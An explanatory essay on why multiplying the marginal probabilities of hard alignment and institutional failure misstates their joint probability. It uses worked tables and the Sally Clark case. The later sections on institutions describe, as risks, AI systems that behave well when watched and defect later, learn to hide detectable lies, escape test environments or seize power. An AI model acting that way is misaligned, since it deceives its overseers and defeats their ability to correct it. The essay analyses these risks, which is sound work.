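# Multiplying Marginal Instead of Conditional Probabilities for Alignment Difficulty and Institutional Failure

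## What do the two probabilities refer to?

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI often rest on two premises. The first is that alignment is hard, where alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals that people intended for it. The second is that institutions fail, meaning that the companies, governments and other bodies that could have stopped a dangerous system do not stop it. Someone who is unsure of both premises might give the first a 40% chance and the second a 50% chance, then multiply them to get a 20% chance that both are true.

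The 20% does not follow from the other two numbers, although the calculation looks sensible. The next section shows why, and how far off the 20% can be. Much of the trouble comes from being unclear about what the 50% is a probability of, so we first need some definitions.

### Two events and a date

Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define misalignment as an AI's tendency to put its abilities to uses that go against what people intend or value, or against their norms. To call alignment hard is to say that avoiding this takes a lot of effort, but a lot compared with what? Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, has a useful answer. One premise of his argument is that systems which would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems which would, but which are "at least superficially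 attractive to deploy anyway". The premise is about the gap in difficulty between the safe product and the tempting one. Widening it from power-seeking to unintended goals in general, and keeping his date, gives the first event:

H is the claim that, among the advanced AI systems people can build by 2070, those that reliably pursue intended goals are much harder to build than useful ones that do not.

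The event on the institutional side is:

F: By 2070, developers, governments and other bodies have failed to prevent the building and use of dangerous misaligned systems.

H can be true whether or not anyone solves the problem, just as landing people on the Moon was hard even though it was done. F is an event, not a trait of institutions. A country can have weak regulators and reckless companies and still reach 2070 without F occurring, if nobody ever had much reason to build the misaligned version.

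The date is somewhat arbitrary, but there has to be one, and it has to be the same for both events. Carlsmith picked 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask that anyone who assigns such a probability first define the event, the setting in which people use the AI and the period covered. Published figures cover very different periods. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use a time frame of a few thousand years. If someone took a probability of institutional failure from their framework and multiplied it by a probability of hard alignment by 2070, the result would not be the probability of any well-defined event.

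H is also a yes-or-no claim about difficulty, which comes in degrees. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, uses a scale by Chris Olah that runs from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, up to P vs. NP, the most famous problem in theoretical computer science. Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible and is somewhat sceptical of the P vs. NP end. Anyone estimating the probability of H has to choose where on this scale "much harder" begins. If the line is just below Apollo, H covers a fairly wide range of cases. Moving the line close to P vs. NP makes H less likely but leaves only the hardest cases, and institutions presumably fail in a larger share of them. So two people who draw the line in different places can't use each other's probabilities, even if they both say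 "much harder".

### Why people split the risk in two

Neither hard alignment nor weak institutions would necessarily lead to disaster alone. If alignment is hard but institutions stop anyone from running dangerous systems, either permanently or until someone solves the problem, those systems can't do the damage. If institutions are weak but alignment is easy, even a developer in a hurry will probably end up with an aligned system, because aligning it takes almost no extra effort.

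Carlsmith's later essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* names the two halves. The "problem profile" is the set of technical facts that determine how hard alignment is, such as which training methods tend to produce an AI that schemes against its developers. Nobody controls these facts. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles that civilization would survive. In Carlsmith's model, survival depends on each developer keeping its capability frontier (the most powerful systems it has built so far) within its safety range (the most powerful systems it could build safely). Safety research widens the range, risk evaluation tracks where the frontier is relative to it, and restraint keeps the frontier from crossing the edge. A civilization that is bad at all three can still survive an easy problem profile, because the safety range is wide to begin with.

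Safety research is part of the competence profile, since that profile includes solving alignment. The other probability concerns only how difficult the problem is, which matches the definition of H above.

Cappelen and colleagues arrive at a similar structure by considering four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Any one of these is enough, so destruction requires all four to fail. They compare this to a series of four coin tosses in which heads means survival and humanity tosses the next coin only if the last one came up tails. With a 50% chance of tails on each toss, the chance of destruction is 6.25%.

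The multiplication is valid there because the third coin is tossed only if the first two have landed tails, so its bias is already its probability of landing tails given those two results.

### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

A probability in this field is a credence, meaning how strongly a person believes a claim given what they know. It isn't a measured frequency, because nobody can rerun the century and count how often alignment turns out to be hard. Alignment either is hard or isn't, and the 40% describes someone's uncertainty about which. "Hard worlds" and "easy worlds" are the ways things might be, for all that person knows, and each world gets a share of their credence. Credences follow the same arithmetic as proportions of things one can count, so an example with counts can illustrate them.

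A commuter keeps notes on 100 winter mornings, writing down whether there was ice on the line and whether the train was late.

| | Train late | Train on time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ice | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| No ice | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The marginal probability of a late train is 25%. It covers all 100 mornings, icy or not, and is called marginal because it comes from the total in the margin of the table. The joint probability of ice and a late train is 15%, since both occurred on 15 of the 100 mornings. For the conditional probability of a late train given ice, the commuter looks only at the 20 icy mornings. The train was late on 15 of them, so the probability is 75%. In symbols these are P(late), P(ice and late) and P(late|ice), where the upright bar means "given". The order around the bar matters. P(ice|late) is 60%, because 15 of the 25 late mornings were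 icy.

The joint probability can be reached from either side. Ice came on 20% of mornings and the train was late on 75% of those, and 20% of mornings times 75% is 15%. Or one can begin with the late trains, which were 25% of the total, take the 60% of them that were icy, and again get 15%. For H and F this is the product rule:

P(H and F) = P(H) × P(F|H) = P(F) × P(H|F)

The rule holds for any two events, connected or not, provided the one after the bar has some chance of happening. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out for a product of the same form, it is an accounting identity and can't show what causes what. For example, ice causes train delays and train delays don't cause ice, but the probability of both can be calculated by starting with either one.

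A second rule recovers the marginal probability from the conditional ones. The train was late on 75% of the 20 icy mornings and on 12.5% of the 80 others, which is 15 mornings plus 10, or 25 in all. This is the rule of total probability:

P(F) = P(H) × P(F|H) + P(not H) × P(F|not H)

The marginal probability of institutional failure is the average of its probability if alignment is hard and its probability if alignment is easy, weighted by how likely each case is.

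People do use this rule in estimates of AI risk, sometimes starting from the institutional side. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, distinguishes levels of political will to deal with misalignment and gives the risk of an AI takeover at each, from 7% under Plan A, the best case, to 75% under Plan E, the worst. A table that Charbel Raphael posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, combines these figures with a probability for each level:

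| Plan | Probability of this level of will | Takeover risk at this level | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | 10% | 13% | 1.30% |
| C | 25% | 20% | 5.00% |
| D | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| E | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| All | 100% | | 38.15% |

Each row applies the product rule, and the rows sum to the marginal probability of takeover, about 38%. A marginal probability can be correct and still poorly describe every situation it averages over. Of the five levels here, Plan D is closest to the average, with a takeover risk of 45%, while the risk under Plan A is less than a fifth of the average.

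Two events are independent if one happening doesn't change the probability of the other, so that P(F|H) equals P(F). P(H) × P(F) gives the joint probability if and only if the events are independent. The commuter's ice and delays are far from independent. The train was late on 25% of all mornings, so if ice made no difference, it would also have been late on 25% of the icy mornings, which is 5, but according to the notes it was late on 15 of them.

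### One question with two readings

The question "How likely are institutions to fail?" can refer to P(F), which averages over easy and hard worlds, or to P(F|H), which covers only hard worlds. Suppose a forecaster gives H a 40% chance and thinks institutions would fail in 80% of hard worlds and 30% of easy ones. Then P(F) is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%, while P(F|H) is 80%. The forecaster could sincerely give either number as an answer.

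The calculation at the start looks the same whether its 50% refers to hard worlds or to all worlds. If it refers to hard worlds, 20% is correct by the product rule (40% × 50%). If it is an average over all worlds, 20% is correct only if alignment difficulty and institutional failure are independent, which nobody in the example has argued.

"Alignment is hard, and institutions will fail" could be two separate forecasts, or the second half could take the first for granted. Context probably affects which reading people choose. Someone who has just spent an hour on why alignment might be hard is likely to assume that it is when the conversation turns to governments. The word "fail" may encourage the same assumption, since it suggests a difficult task. Someone asked about institutional failure without that context, say in a survey about trust in regulators, has less reason to assume any particular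 level of difficulty and may well give a probability closer to an average across the levels.

Careful writers avoid this problem by stating what they are supposing. Carlsmith's 2021 report marks each premise after the first with a bar and the numbers of the premises it takes as given. Cappelen and colleagues use words instead, supposing that the earlier layers of safety have failed and then asking about the next one. For H and F, it would be enough to ask, "Suppose alignment turns out to be hard. How likely are institutions to fail then?"

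### Catastrophe without H or without F

Even a correct value of P(H and F) can differ from the probability of catastrophe. It can be higher, because dangerous misaligned systems might be used but do only limited damage before somebody shuts them down. It can also be lower, because catastrophe can happen in other ways.

F can happen without H. At the easy end of the scale, developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can readily detect. Hubinger says "We could still fail, even in that world", though he doesn't expect it. For example, F would happen if a company skipped a cheap precaution because a rival was close behind.

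Some routes need no misaligned system, and so neither H nor F. One is malicious use, in which an AI does what its user wants and the user wants to cause harm. Another is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "passive loss of control", in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions of society that human control erodes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related argument that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption would be sufficient.

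The full sum therefore has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(H and F) × P(catastrophe | H and F) + P(not both) × P(catastrophe | not both)

Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential risk in the same way, but around a different event. They separate permanent losses that involve a civilization-scale disaster from those that don't, such as a gradual loss of human influence. They note that leaving out the second group amounts to assuming its probability is zero. Anyone who gives P(H and F) as their probability of catastrophe makes the same assumption about catastrophes that don't involve both H and F. This omission is also an objection to estimates built in stages, as discussed later.

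## How large is the error from multiplying marginals?

Suppose a forecaster gives hard alignment a 40% chance and thinks institutions would fail in 80% of hard worlds and 30% of easy ones. Out of 100 equally likely worlds, alignment is hard in 40, and institutions fail in 32 of those. Alignment is easy in the other 60, and institutions fail in 18 of those.

| | Institutions fail | Institutions cope | Total |
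| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment hard | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Alignment easy | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

P(H and F) is the top left cell, 0.32, and the product rule gives the same figure (0.4 × 0.8). Multiplying the marginals gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the forecaster misses 12 of the 32 worlds in which both things go wrong.

Multiplying the marginals moves those 12 failures to worlds where alignment is easy and a failure is less likely to end badly. It gives a table with the same totals but a 50% failure rate in both rows, so that institutions fail in 20 hard worlds and 30 easy ones. Because both totals still match what the forecaster believes, checking them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

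### The gap and the ratio

For the general formula, start with the true answer minus the marginal product. Both contain P(H), so it comes out as a factor:

P(H and F) − P(H) × P(F) = P(H) × [P(F|H) − P(F)]

Expanding the P(F) in the bracket by the rule of total probability and collecting terms gives

P(F|H) − P(F) = (1 − P(H)) × [P(F|H) − P(F|not H)]

and therefore

gap = P(H) × (1 − P(H)) × [P(F|H) − P(F|not H)]

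With the forecaster's numbers this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12.

The term in brackets is the probability of institutional failure if alignment is difficult minus the probability if it is not, here 50 percentage points. If the difference is zero, the events are independent and multiplying the marginals is exact. Only this term can be negative, and when it is, the product of the marginals is too high instead of too low.

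P(H) × (1 − P(H)) peaks at 0.25 when P(H) is 0.5 and falls to zero as the forecaster becomes certain about H either way. The two methods agree when alignment is certain to be hard, because the marginal and conditional probabilities of institutional failure are then equal, and when it is certain to be easy, because both products are zero. The gap therefore can't exceed 25 percentage points, and it gets that large only if P(H) is 0.5 and difficulty completely determines whether institutions fail.

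Dividing instead of subtracting gives a simpler formula, because P(H) cancels:

true answer ÷ marginal product = P(F|H) ÷ P(F) = 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6

Multiplying the product of the marginals by this ratio, P(F|H) ÷ P(F), gives the correct joint probability. Because P(F|H) can't be more than 1, the ratio can't be more than 1 ÷ P(F), which is 2 in the example. The ratio also equals P(H|F) ÷ P(H), which is again 1.6, so it can't be more than 1 ÷ P(H) either. These limits are low when both events are fairly common, but when both are rare, the shortcut can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

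### The error for people who think hard alignment unlikely

Suppose several forecasters agree about institutions, with failure in 80% of hard worlds and 30% of easy ones, and disagree only about P(H).

| P(H) | P(F) | Marginal product | True answer | Gap | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.08 | 0.045 | 2.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 1.45 |
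| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.455 | 0.56 | 0.105 | 1.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.72 | 0.045 | 1.07 |

The gap is 4.5 percentage points at both 0.1 and 0.9, but it is more than half of the true answer at 0.1 and a sixteenth of it at 0.9.

This happens because P(F) is an average of P(F|H) and P(F|not H), and P(H) sets the weights. For the forecaster at 0.1, the problem is easy in nine worlds out of ten, so their P(F) of 0.35 mostly reflects how institutions handle an easy problem. They then use it to estimate what happens when the problem is hard. The forecaster at 0.9 makes the same mistake, but the problem is hard in nearly all of their worlds, so their P(F) of 0.75 is already close to the 0.8 they need. As P(H) approaches zero, the ratio approaches P(F|H) ÷ P(F|not H), which is about 2.7 here.

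So a sceptic about alignment difficulty who reports a 3.5% chance of both events is reporting less than the 8% implied by their own beliefs about difficulty and institutions.

The shortcut also exaggerates disagreement. The forecasters at 0.1 and 0.9 differ by a factor of nine (0.08 against 0.72). If both multiply marginals, they appear to differ by a factor of 19, and an observer might look for a disagreement about governments that doesn't exist.

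### What the marginals alone allow

Now suppose the forecaster publishes only the two marginals, 40% and 50%. What can a reader conclude about the chance of both?

The marginals constrain the joint probability very little. Of 100 worlds, 40 are hard, and institutions fail in 50. If institutions fail in all 40 hard worlds, the joint probability is 0.4. If they cope in all 40, which is possible because they cope in 50 worlds overall, it is 0. Anything in between is also possible. The product of the marginals, 0.20, is in the middle of this range, but the marginals give no reason to prefer it to 0.05 or 0.35.

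The joint probability can't be higher than the smaller of the two marginals. It can't be lower than P(H) + P(F) − 1, or than zero if that sum is negative. These limits are the Fréchet bounds. For the forecaster at 0.9 they are fairly tight, from 0.65 to 0.75, because two very likely events have to overlap. For the forecaster at 0.1 they run from 0 to 0.1, so the true joint probability could be anywhere from zero to almost three times the marginal product of 0.035.

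A reader who knows P(H), P(F) and either of the two conditional probabilities of failure can fill in the whole table of worlds and calculate the error.

When events are rare, the marginal product falls near the bottom of the range of possible joint probabilities. If two events each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, the probability of both can be anything from 0 to 1 in 1,000, and the marginal product is 1 in a million. Assuming independence is then close to assuming that the events never happen together. In the best-known real instance of this error, a jury heard a number calculated this way.

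### The Sally Clark case

In November 1999 a jury in Chester, England, convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. Christopher had died in December 1996 at 11 weeks old and Harry in January 1998 at 8 weeks. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified for the prosecution that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. Cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), is the sudden death of a baby for which investigators can find no cause.

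*Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, which the statistician wrote for Clark's appeal, traces the figure to a study of about 470,000 births in five regions of England. The study identified three risk factors: a smoker in the household, no earned income, and a mother under 27 who already had a child. None applied to the Clarks. For families with none of these risk factors, the estimated rate was 1 cot death in 8,543 births, and Meadow got his figure by multiplying 8,543 by itself.

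The correct calculation is the chance that the first child dies this way times the chance that the second does, given that the first has. Meadow used 1 in 8,543 for both. As Dawid says, this works "if, and only if" the second child's risk is still 1 in 8,543 once we know about the first death. This is the same condition as P(F|H) = P(F).

The Royal Statistical Society (2001) called the calculation "statistically invalid", because nobody had given evidence that the deaths were independent and because families may share unknown genetic or environmental factors that predispose babies to SIDS. A first death makes it more likely that a family has such factors, and so raises the risk to the next child. The society expected the error to be very large and to make two natural deaths look rarer than they are. Dawid considers the defence that Meadow assumed independence as a neutral starting point,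 for lack of anything better, and rejects it, calling independence "a very extreme and a priori unreasonable position".

Campbell, Hall and colleagues (2008) show in *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)* how such dependence can arise even if one death has no effect on the next. They modelled 100 million births using the risks from the same study, which range from 1 in 8,543 for families with none of the three factors to 1 in 214 for families with all three. They assumed that, within each group, a first death did not change the risk of a second. Families with all three factors had 1.7% of the births but about 11% of the first deaths, so families who had lost one baby were, on average, at higher risk. Their modelled risk of losing another was 1 in 679, about twice the risk in the whole population.

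This doesn't directly refute Meadow, since the 1 in 8,543 figure already allows for the three known factors. Campbell and colleagues agree that multiplying would be fine if no other factors mattered, but it is hard to tell whether any do. The version of the model with high rates of the risk factors predicted 14 second deaths in a support programme for bereaved families, and there were 18. The difference is within the model's margin of error, but Campbell and colleagues take it as a sign that other factors exist. They also say that nobody can quantify the extra risk for a particular family.

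Direct measurements give a rough idea of the error's size across all families. Garstang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent sudden unexpected death in infancy*, followed 6,608 babies whom bereaved UK families had registered with the same programme between 2000 and 2015. The rate of second sudden deaths was 3.93 per 1,000 births, which they describe as ten times the general rate. That ratio is somewhat too high, because the 3.93 includes deaths later attributed to illness, accident or homicide, while the general rates used for comparison, 0.31 per 1,000 in 2016 and 0.43 in 2006, cover only unexplained deaths. Counting only unexplained second deaths gives 2.27 per 1,000, roughly five to seven times the general rate. This is the same kind of ratio as the 1.6 in the AI example. It is still rough, because families chose whether to register, and those who did may not be typical. The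 review *How common is repeat sudden infant death syndrome* (2008) examined eight earlier studies, whose ratios ranged from 1.7 to 10.1, and found that none met its standards.

Sesardic (2007), in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder*, defends Meadow. He says that independence is a question for paediatricians, not statisticians, and quotes many specialists who thought a second cot death no more likely than a first. He also does not accept that the error must go in one direction, because parents who have lost a baby might take such care of the next one that its risk falls below average. He estimates that a first death makes a second at most about four times as likely, which would raise Meadow's figure from 1 in 73 million to 1 in 18 million.

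Sesardic is right that the rules of probability can't establish whether cot deaths are independent. But the later data count against his point about careful parents. The babies that Garstang and colleagues followed were in a programme that provided regular home visits and breathing monitors, and they still died at several times the general rate. For families with none of the known risk factors, like the Clarks, the multiplier remains uncertain, and a factor of four is not obviously wrong.

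Other corrections are much larger, but dependence explains only part of them. Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, puts the chance of two cot deaths at about 1 in 130,000, using an estimate by the mathematician Ray Hill that siblings of a cot-death baby are 10 to 22 times as likely to die the same way. That is 560 times Meadow's figure. But Joyce starts from the risk for all families, 1 in 1,303, instead of the 1 in 8,543 for families like the Clarks. Squaring 1 in 1,303 gives 1 in 1.7 million, so the different starting point accounts for a factor of about 43 and dependence for a factor of about 13.

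The starting figure of 1 in 8,543 was also uncertain. Dawid estimates that the data were compatible with a rate about three times as high, and squaring that rate gives about 1 in 9 million before allowing for dependence.

The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in January 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results suggesting that Harry might have died of an infection. In the judgment, *Clark, R v*, Lord Justice Kay (2003) added that the statistics would probably have been "a quite distinct basis" for allowing the appeal. Kay also gave a non-mathematical reason to doubt them. Harry had been in the support programme for babies born after a cot death, and there would have been little need for the programme if the chance of a second death really were 1 in 73 million.

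### The prosecutor's fallacy is a different mistake

People often remember the Clark case for another error, the prosecutor's fallacy. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), some newspapers reported 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental. But the figure was meant to be the chance that a family like the Clarks would lose two babies to SIDS. The chance that two babies died of SIDS, given that both are dead, depends on how likely two SIDS deaths are compared with the alternatives, such as two murders in one family, which are also extremely rare.

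Dawid illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose that 1 family in 5 million loses two babies to SIDS and 1 in 15 million loses two to murder. Among 150 million families, 30 would lose two babies to SIDS and 10 would lose two to murder. If no other explanation is possible and there is no further evidence, a family known to have lost two babies is three times as likely to have lost them to SIDS as to murder. The probability of SIDS is therefore 75%, even though any given family had only a 1 in 5 million chance of losing two babies that way.

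Meadow used a marginal probability where he needed a conditional one. The prosecutor's fallacy is a different error, which swaps the events in a conditional probability. Avoiding one doesn't prevent the other. A witness could correctly calculate the chance of two cot deaths, allowing for dependence, and a juror could still mistake it for the chance that the defendant is innocent. A juror could also understand what the 1 in 73 million was supposed to mean without realizing that the number was wrong.

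That reversal can happen with H and F too. The forecaster's P(F|H) is 80%, but of the 50 worlds in which institutions fail, 32 are hard, so P(H|F) is 64%. Someone who multiplies the 40% chance of hard alignment by 64% gets 25.6%. Like the 20%, this is too low, but the error comes from using the wrong conditional probability rather than a marginal one.

Meadow's mistake has no settled name. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* suggests "independence fallacy", and applies the term even when the events might be independent but nobody knows whether they are. By that standard, multiplying marginals can be a fallacy even when the result happens to be correct.

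### When the shortcut does little harm

Multiplying marginals works well enough when alignment difficulty has little effect on whether institutions fail. Suppose they would fail in 55% of hard worlds and 45% of easy ones, and H again has a 40% chance. P(F) is then 49%, so the product of the marginals is 19.6%, while the true joint probability is 22%. Few people know their credences precisely enough for that difference to matter. However, a forecaster can only know that the two conditionals are close by estimating both, and one of them is P(F|H), so they no longer need the shortcut.

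The error is also small when P(H) is close to 1. If P(H) is 95%, with the original conditional probabilities of 80% and 30%, the marginal product is 73.6% and the true answer is 76%. Someone this confident that alignment is hard can use either the marginal or the conditional probability of institutional failure with little error, because the marginal is averaged almost entirely over worlds where alignment is hard.

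## Does hard alignment make institutional failure more likely or less?

The examples so far assumed that institutions fail more often in hard worlds than in easy ones, which makes the dependence between H and F positive. The rules of probability don't require this. If the dependence is negative, multiplying marginals overstates the risk, so claiming either sign requires an argument about how institutions behave.

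The sign also depends on what counts as institutional failure. F requires somebody to build and use dangerous misaligned systems, so weak AI laws alone don't count. Governments are probably less likely to pass strict laws if alignment is easy, since few people campaign for strict laws on a technology that works as intended. A forecaster who treats the chance of strict laws as the chance of avoiding F could therefore get the sign wrong.

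### Why failure might be more likely

If a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and needs two months to make its next system safe, it can do the work and stay ahead. If the work takes three years, the company has to choose between losing its lead and releasing a system it doesn't trust. The same managers, working under the same laws, might do the right thing in the first case but not in the second.

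The extra resources or lost capability that alignment requires are usually called the alignment tax. Carlsmith points out that without strong coordination, developers who accept this tax fall behind those who don't. The same is true of people who want to use aligned systems to defend against misaligned ones. Competition can make the problem worse over time. When one developer cuts safety work to keep its position, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs, which gives the first developer a reason to cut more.

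More developers will also be able to build advanced systems as time passes, and Carlsmith expects some of them to be overconfident or reckless. A reckless developer's system will probably be aligned in an easy world, but not in a hard one. So F is more likely in a hard world even if developers are equally careless in both.

None of this makes a race to the bottom inevitable. Carlsmith notes that drug companies also gain a lot from being first, yet regulation, legal liability and market forces have kept their safety standards up. Drug trials are slow and expensive, so this is a fairly encouraging precedent for making companies accept long delays and high expenses for safety. The comparison is limited, though, because an AI system could behave better during testing than after deployment, which a drug can't do.

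Carlsmith worries about AI systems that pass their tests and misbehave later, either because they meet situations that nobody tested or because they can tell when people are watching. He isn't very worried about systems that misbehave in testing, because they aren't much use and even a careless company will hesitate to release them. He compares the systems that pass to chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than humans. The chimps design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but would take power for themselves if they got a good opportunity. Once a pandemic starts, people find it very hard to refuse the chimps' help.

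A misaligned system with long-term goals could behave well for years after its release, until misbehaving was worth the risk of getting caught. By then governments and companies might depend on it. The harder alignment is, the more such systems there are likely to be, and institutions would have to act against them before seeing clear evidence of harm.

### Why failure might be less likely

Difficulty can also make people more careful. Carlsmith observes that if nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people to stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Companies also have financial reasons for caution. He cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders.

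The plane example is weaker than it looks as an argument about H, though, because H says that people can build useful misaligned systems much more easily than aligned ones. If misaligned systems were as obviously bad as planes that crash, they wouldn't be useful, and H would be false. A better argument for negative dependence is that hard alignment leads to failures that people notice and respond to.

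Weak systems are bad at hiding misbehaviour and easy to stop. If alignment is hard, we may therefore see early systems lie to people or break out of their test environments long before any system can cause a catastrophe. People in the field call these warning shots. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to set off what he calls corrective feedback loops, in which companies recall products, governments pass laws and countries reach agreements. A frightening enough failure could even lead to global bans that seem out of the question today. He notes that accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the US, perhaps too much. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

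If alignment is easy, there might be few of these warnings. Governments would then have little reason to build expertise or pass laws, and developers might come to see even simple precautions as a waste of time. F could then happen because somebody complacently skips a precaution that turns out to matter.

Cappelen and colleagues treat accidents as one of three ways the world might come to ban research on more powerful AI, along with careful public reflection and persuasion by AI systems themselves. They see three obstacles to a ban: people don't agree that AI threatens humanity, the benefits of building it are tempting, and each developer expects its rivals to continue if it stops. An accident could change people's minds about the threat. It could also help rivals coordinate by giving them an obvious thing to agree on, such as banning the specific capability that caused the accident.

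To prompt a ban, an accident would have to be large enough to alarm people, and larger accidents are rarer. It would also have to be clearly the fault of an AI system, and not something that a small change to the system would have prevented. Cappelen and colleagues think a near-accident might be enough. They cite the *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended the development of airships, but also note that cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. No ban prompted by an accident has lasted a thousand years. That matters for their time frame of a few thousand years, but much less for F, since a ban would only have to last until 2070.

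They argue that safety work could backfire by preventing a disaster that might have led to a ban on AI. In their Crucial Scenario, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues propose "accident leveraging", which means working to make it more likely that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing an accident avoids the harm it would have done, and any one accident may barely change the chance of a ban. Safety advocates could, for example, hold the whole industry responsible instead of a few bad actors. The proposal may also favour making companies pay for damage after a release over requiring a licence before it.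 This seems much riskier, because it accepts more accidents in return for a response that may not come.

So the case for negative dependence holds only if failures are visible and people are ready to act on them. Good safety work can reduce the number of visible failures without making alignment easier.

### An example with the sign reversed

Suppose this happens often enough that institutions fail in only 40% of hard worlds, compared with 60% of easy ones, where they become complacent. The chance of hard alignment is still 40%.

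| | Institutions fail | Institutions cope | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment hard | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Alignment easy | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

P(F) is 0.52, so the product of the marginals is 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.208. The joint probability is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Multiplying the marginals now overstates the risk by 4.8 percentage points, or 30%.

The forecaster in the previous section had almost the same marginals, but a true joint probability of 0.32, twice as high as here.

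This forecaster's joint probability is lower, but they still expect institutions to fail in 52 worlds out of 100. P(H and F) leaves out the 36 of those worlds in which alignment is easy.

### Would warnings come, and would they help?

Carlsmith thinks it is overoptimistic to rely on warning shots, even if AI improves gradually. People may recognize a problem without being able to solve it, or mistake a superficial fix for a solution. For example, if developers penalize a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting what people will catch, so visible misbehaviour could decline while the underlying problem stays the same. Some developers may also carry on because they think the risk is small or worth taking. Greenhouse gas emissions similarly continued after scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896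 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, makes a more pessimistic argument in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI thinks that a superintelligent system wouldn't make a clumsy takeover attempt that people could stop and learn from. Any disaster that humanity survives would therefore probably involve a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say a smarter AI wouldn't have been fooled.

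MIRI's main precedent is COVID-19. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about lab leaks and about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Nobody has established whether a leak caused the pandemic, but MIRI argues that even a small chance that one did should have been enough to end the riskiest research. As of August 2025, that research continued largely unchecked worldwide, and the issue had become more political, which may have made it harder to deal with.

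MIRI also compares AI developers with NASA's engineers. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, the engineers could work out the probable cause and change the spacecraft. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. A warning is much less useful to people who can't diagnose the problem, although they can still decide to stop.

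MIRI thinks a minor AI disaster could still lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for one. As a precedent, it points out that the US reacted to the September 11 attacks by invading Iraq, which was largely unrelated, because some officials already wanted to. MIRI's idea is close to accident leveraging, except that MIRI wants governments to act without waiting for an accident.

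A response could also backfire. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on Cappelen and colleagues, Grossi (2025) imagines that a warning shot leads to an attempted ban and that funding for AI research dries up. A powerful system appears anyway, mostly because existing AI systems keep improving themselves. Since researchers haven't kept up, their methods for overseeing it are out of date, and the danger is greater than if nobody had tried the ban. Grossi thinks something similar may have happened with nuclear power, where accidents cut off research that could have produced safer reactors. He adds that the new AI might conclude from the attempted ban that humans are a threat to it.

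How much this matters depends on the ban. If it stopped safety research along with everything else and then collapsed, Grossi's scenario seems plausible. But Cappelen and colleagues suggest that careful limits on powerful chips could let relatively safe research continue. If so, a temporary ban might give that research time to catch up. Grossi's argument shows that a strong response to a warning doesn't always reduce the chance of F, but not that strong responses make things worse on average.

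A calculation with invented numbers shows how well warnings would have to work to reverse the sign. Say that institutions fail in 30% of easy worlds, in 90% of hard worlds without a useful warning, and in 20% of hard worlds with one. If useful warnings come in 80% of hard worlds, then

P(F|H) = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 90% = 34%

This rate is still higher than the 30% for easy worlds, even though warnings are common and very effective. Warnings would have to occur in about 86% of hard worlds to make the two rates equal. But if institutions fail in 60% of easy worlds, as in the reversed example, warnings in 43% of hard worlds are enough.

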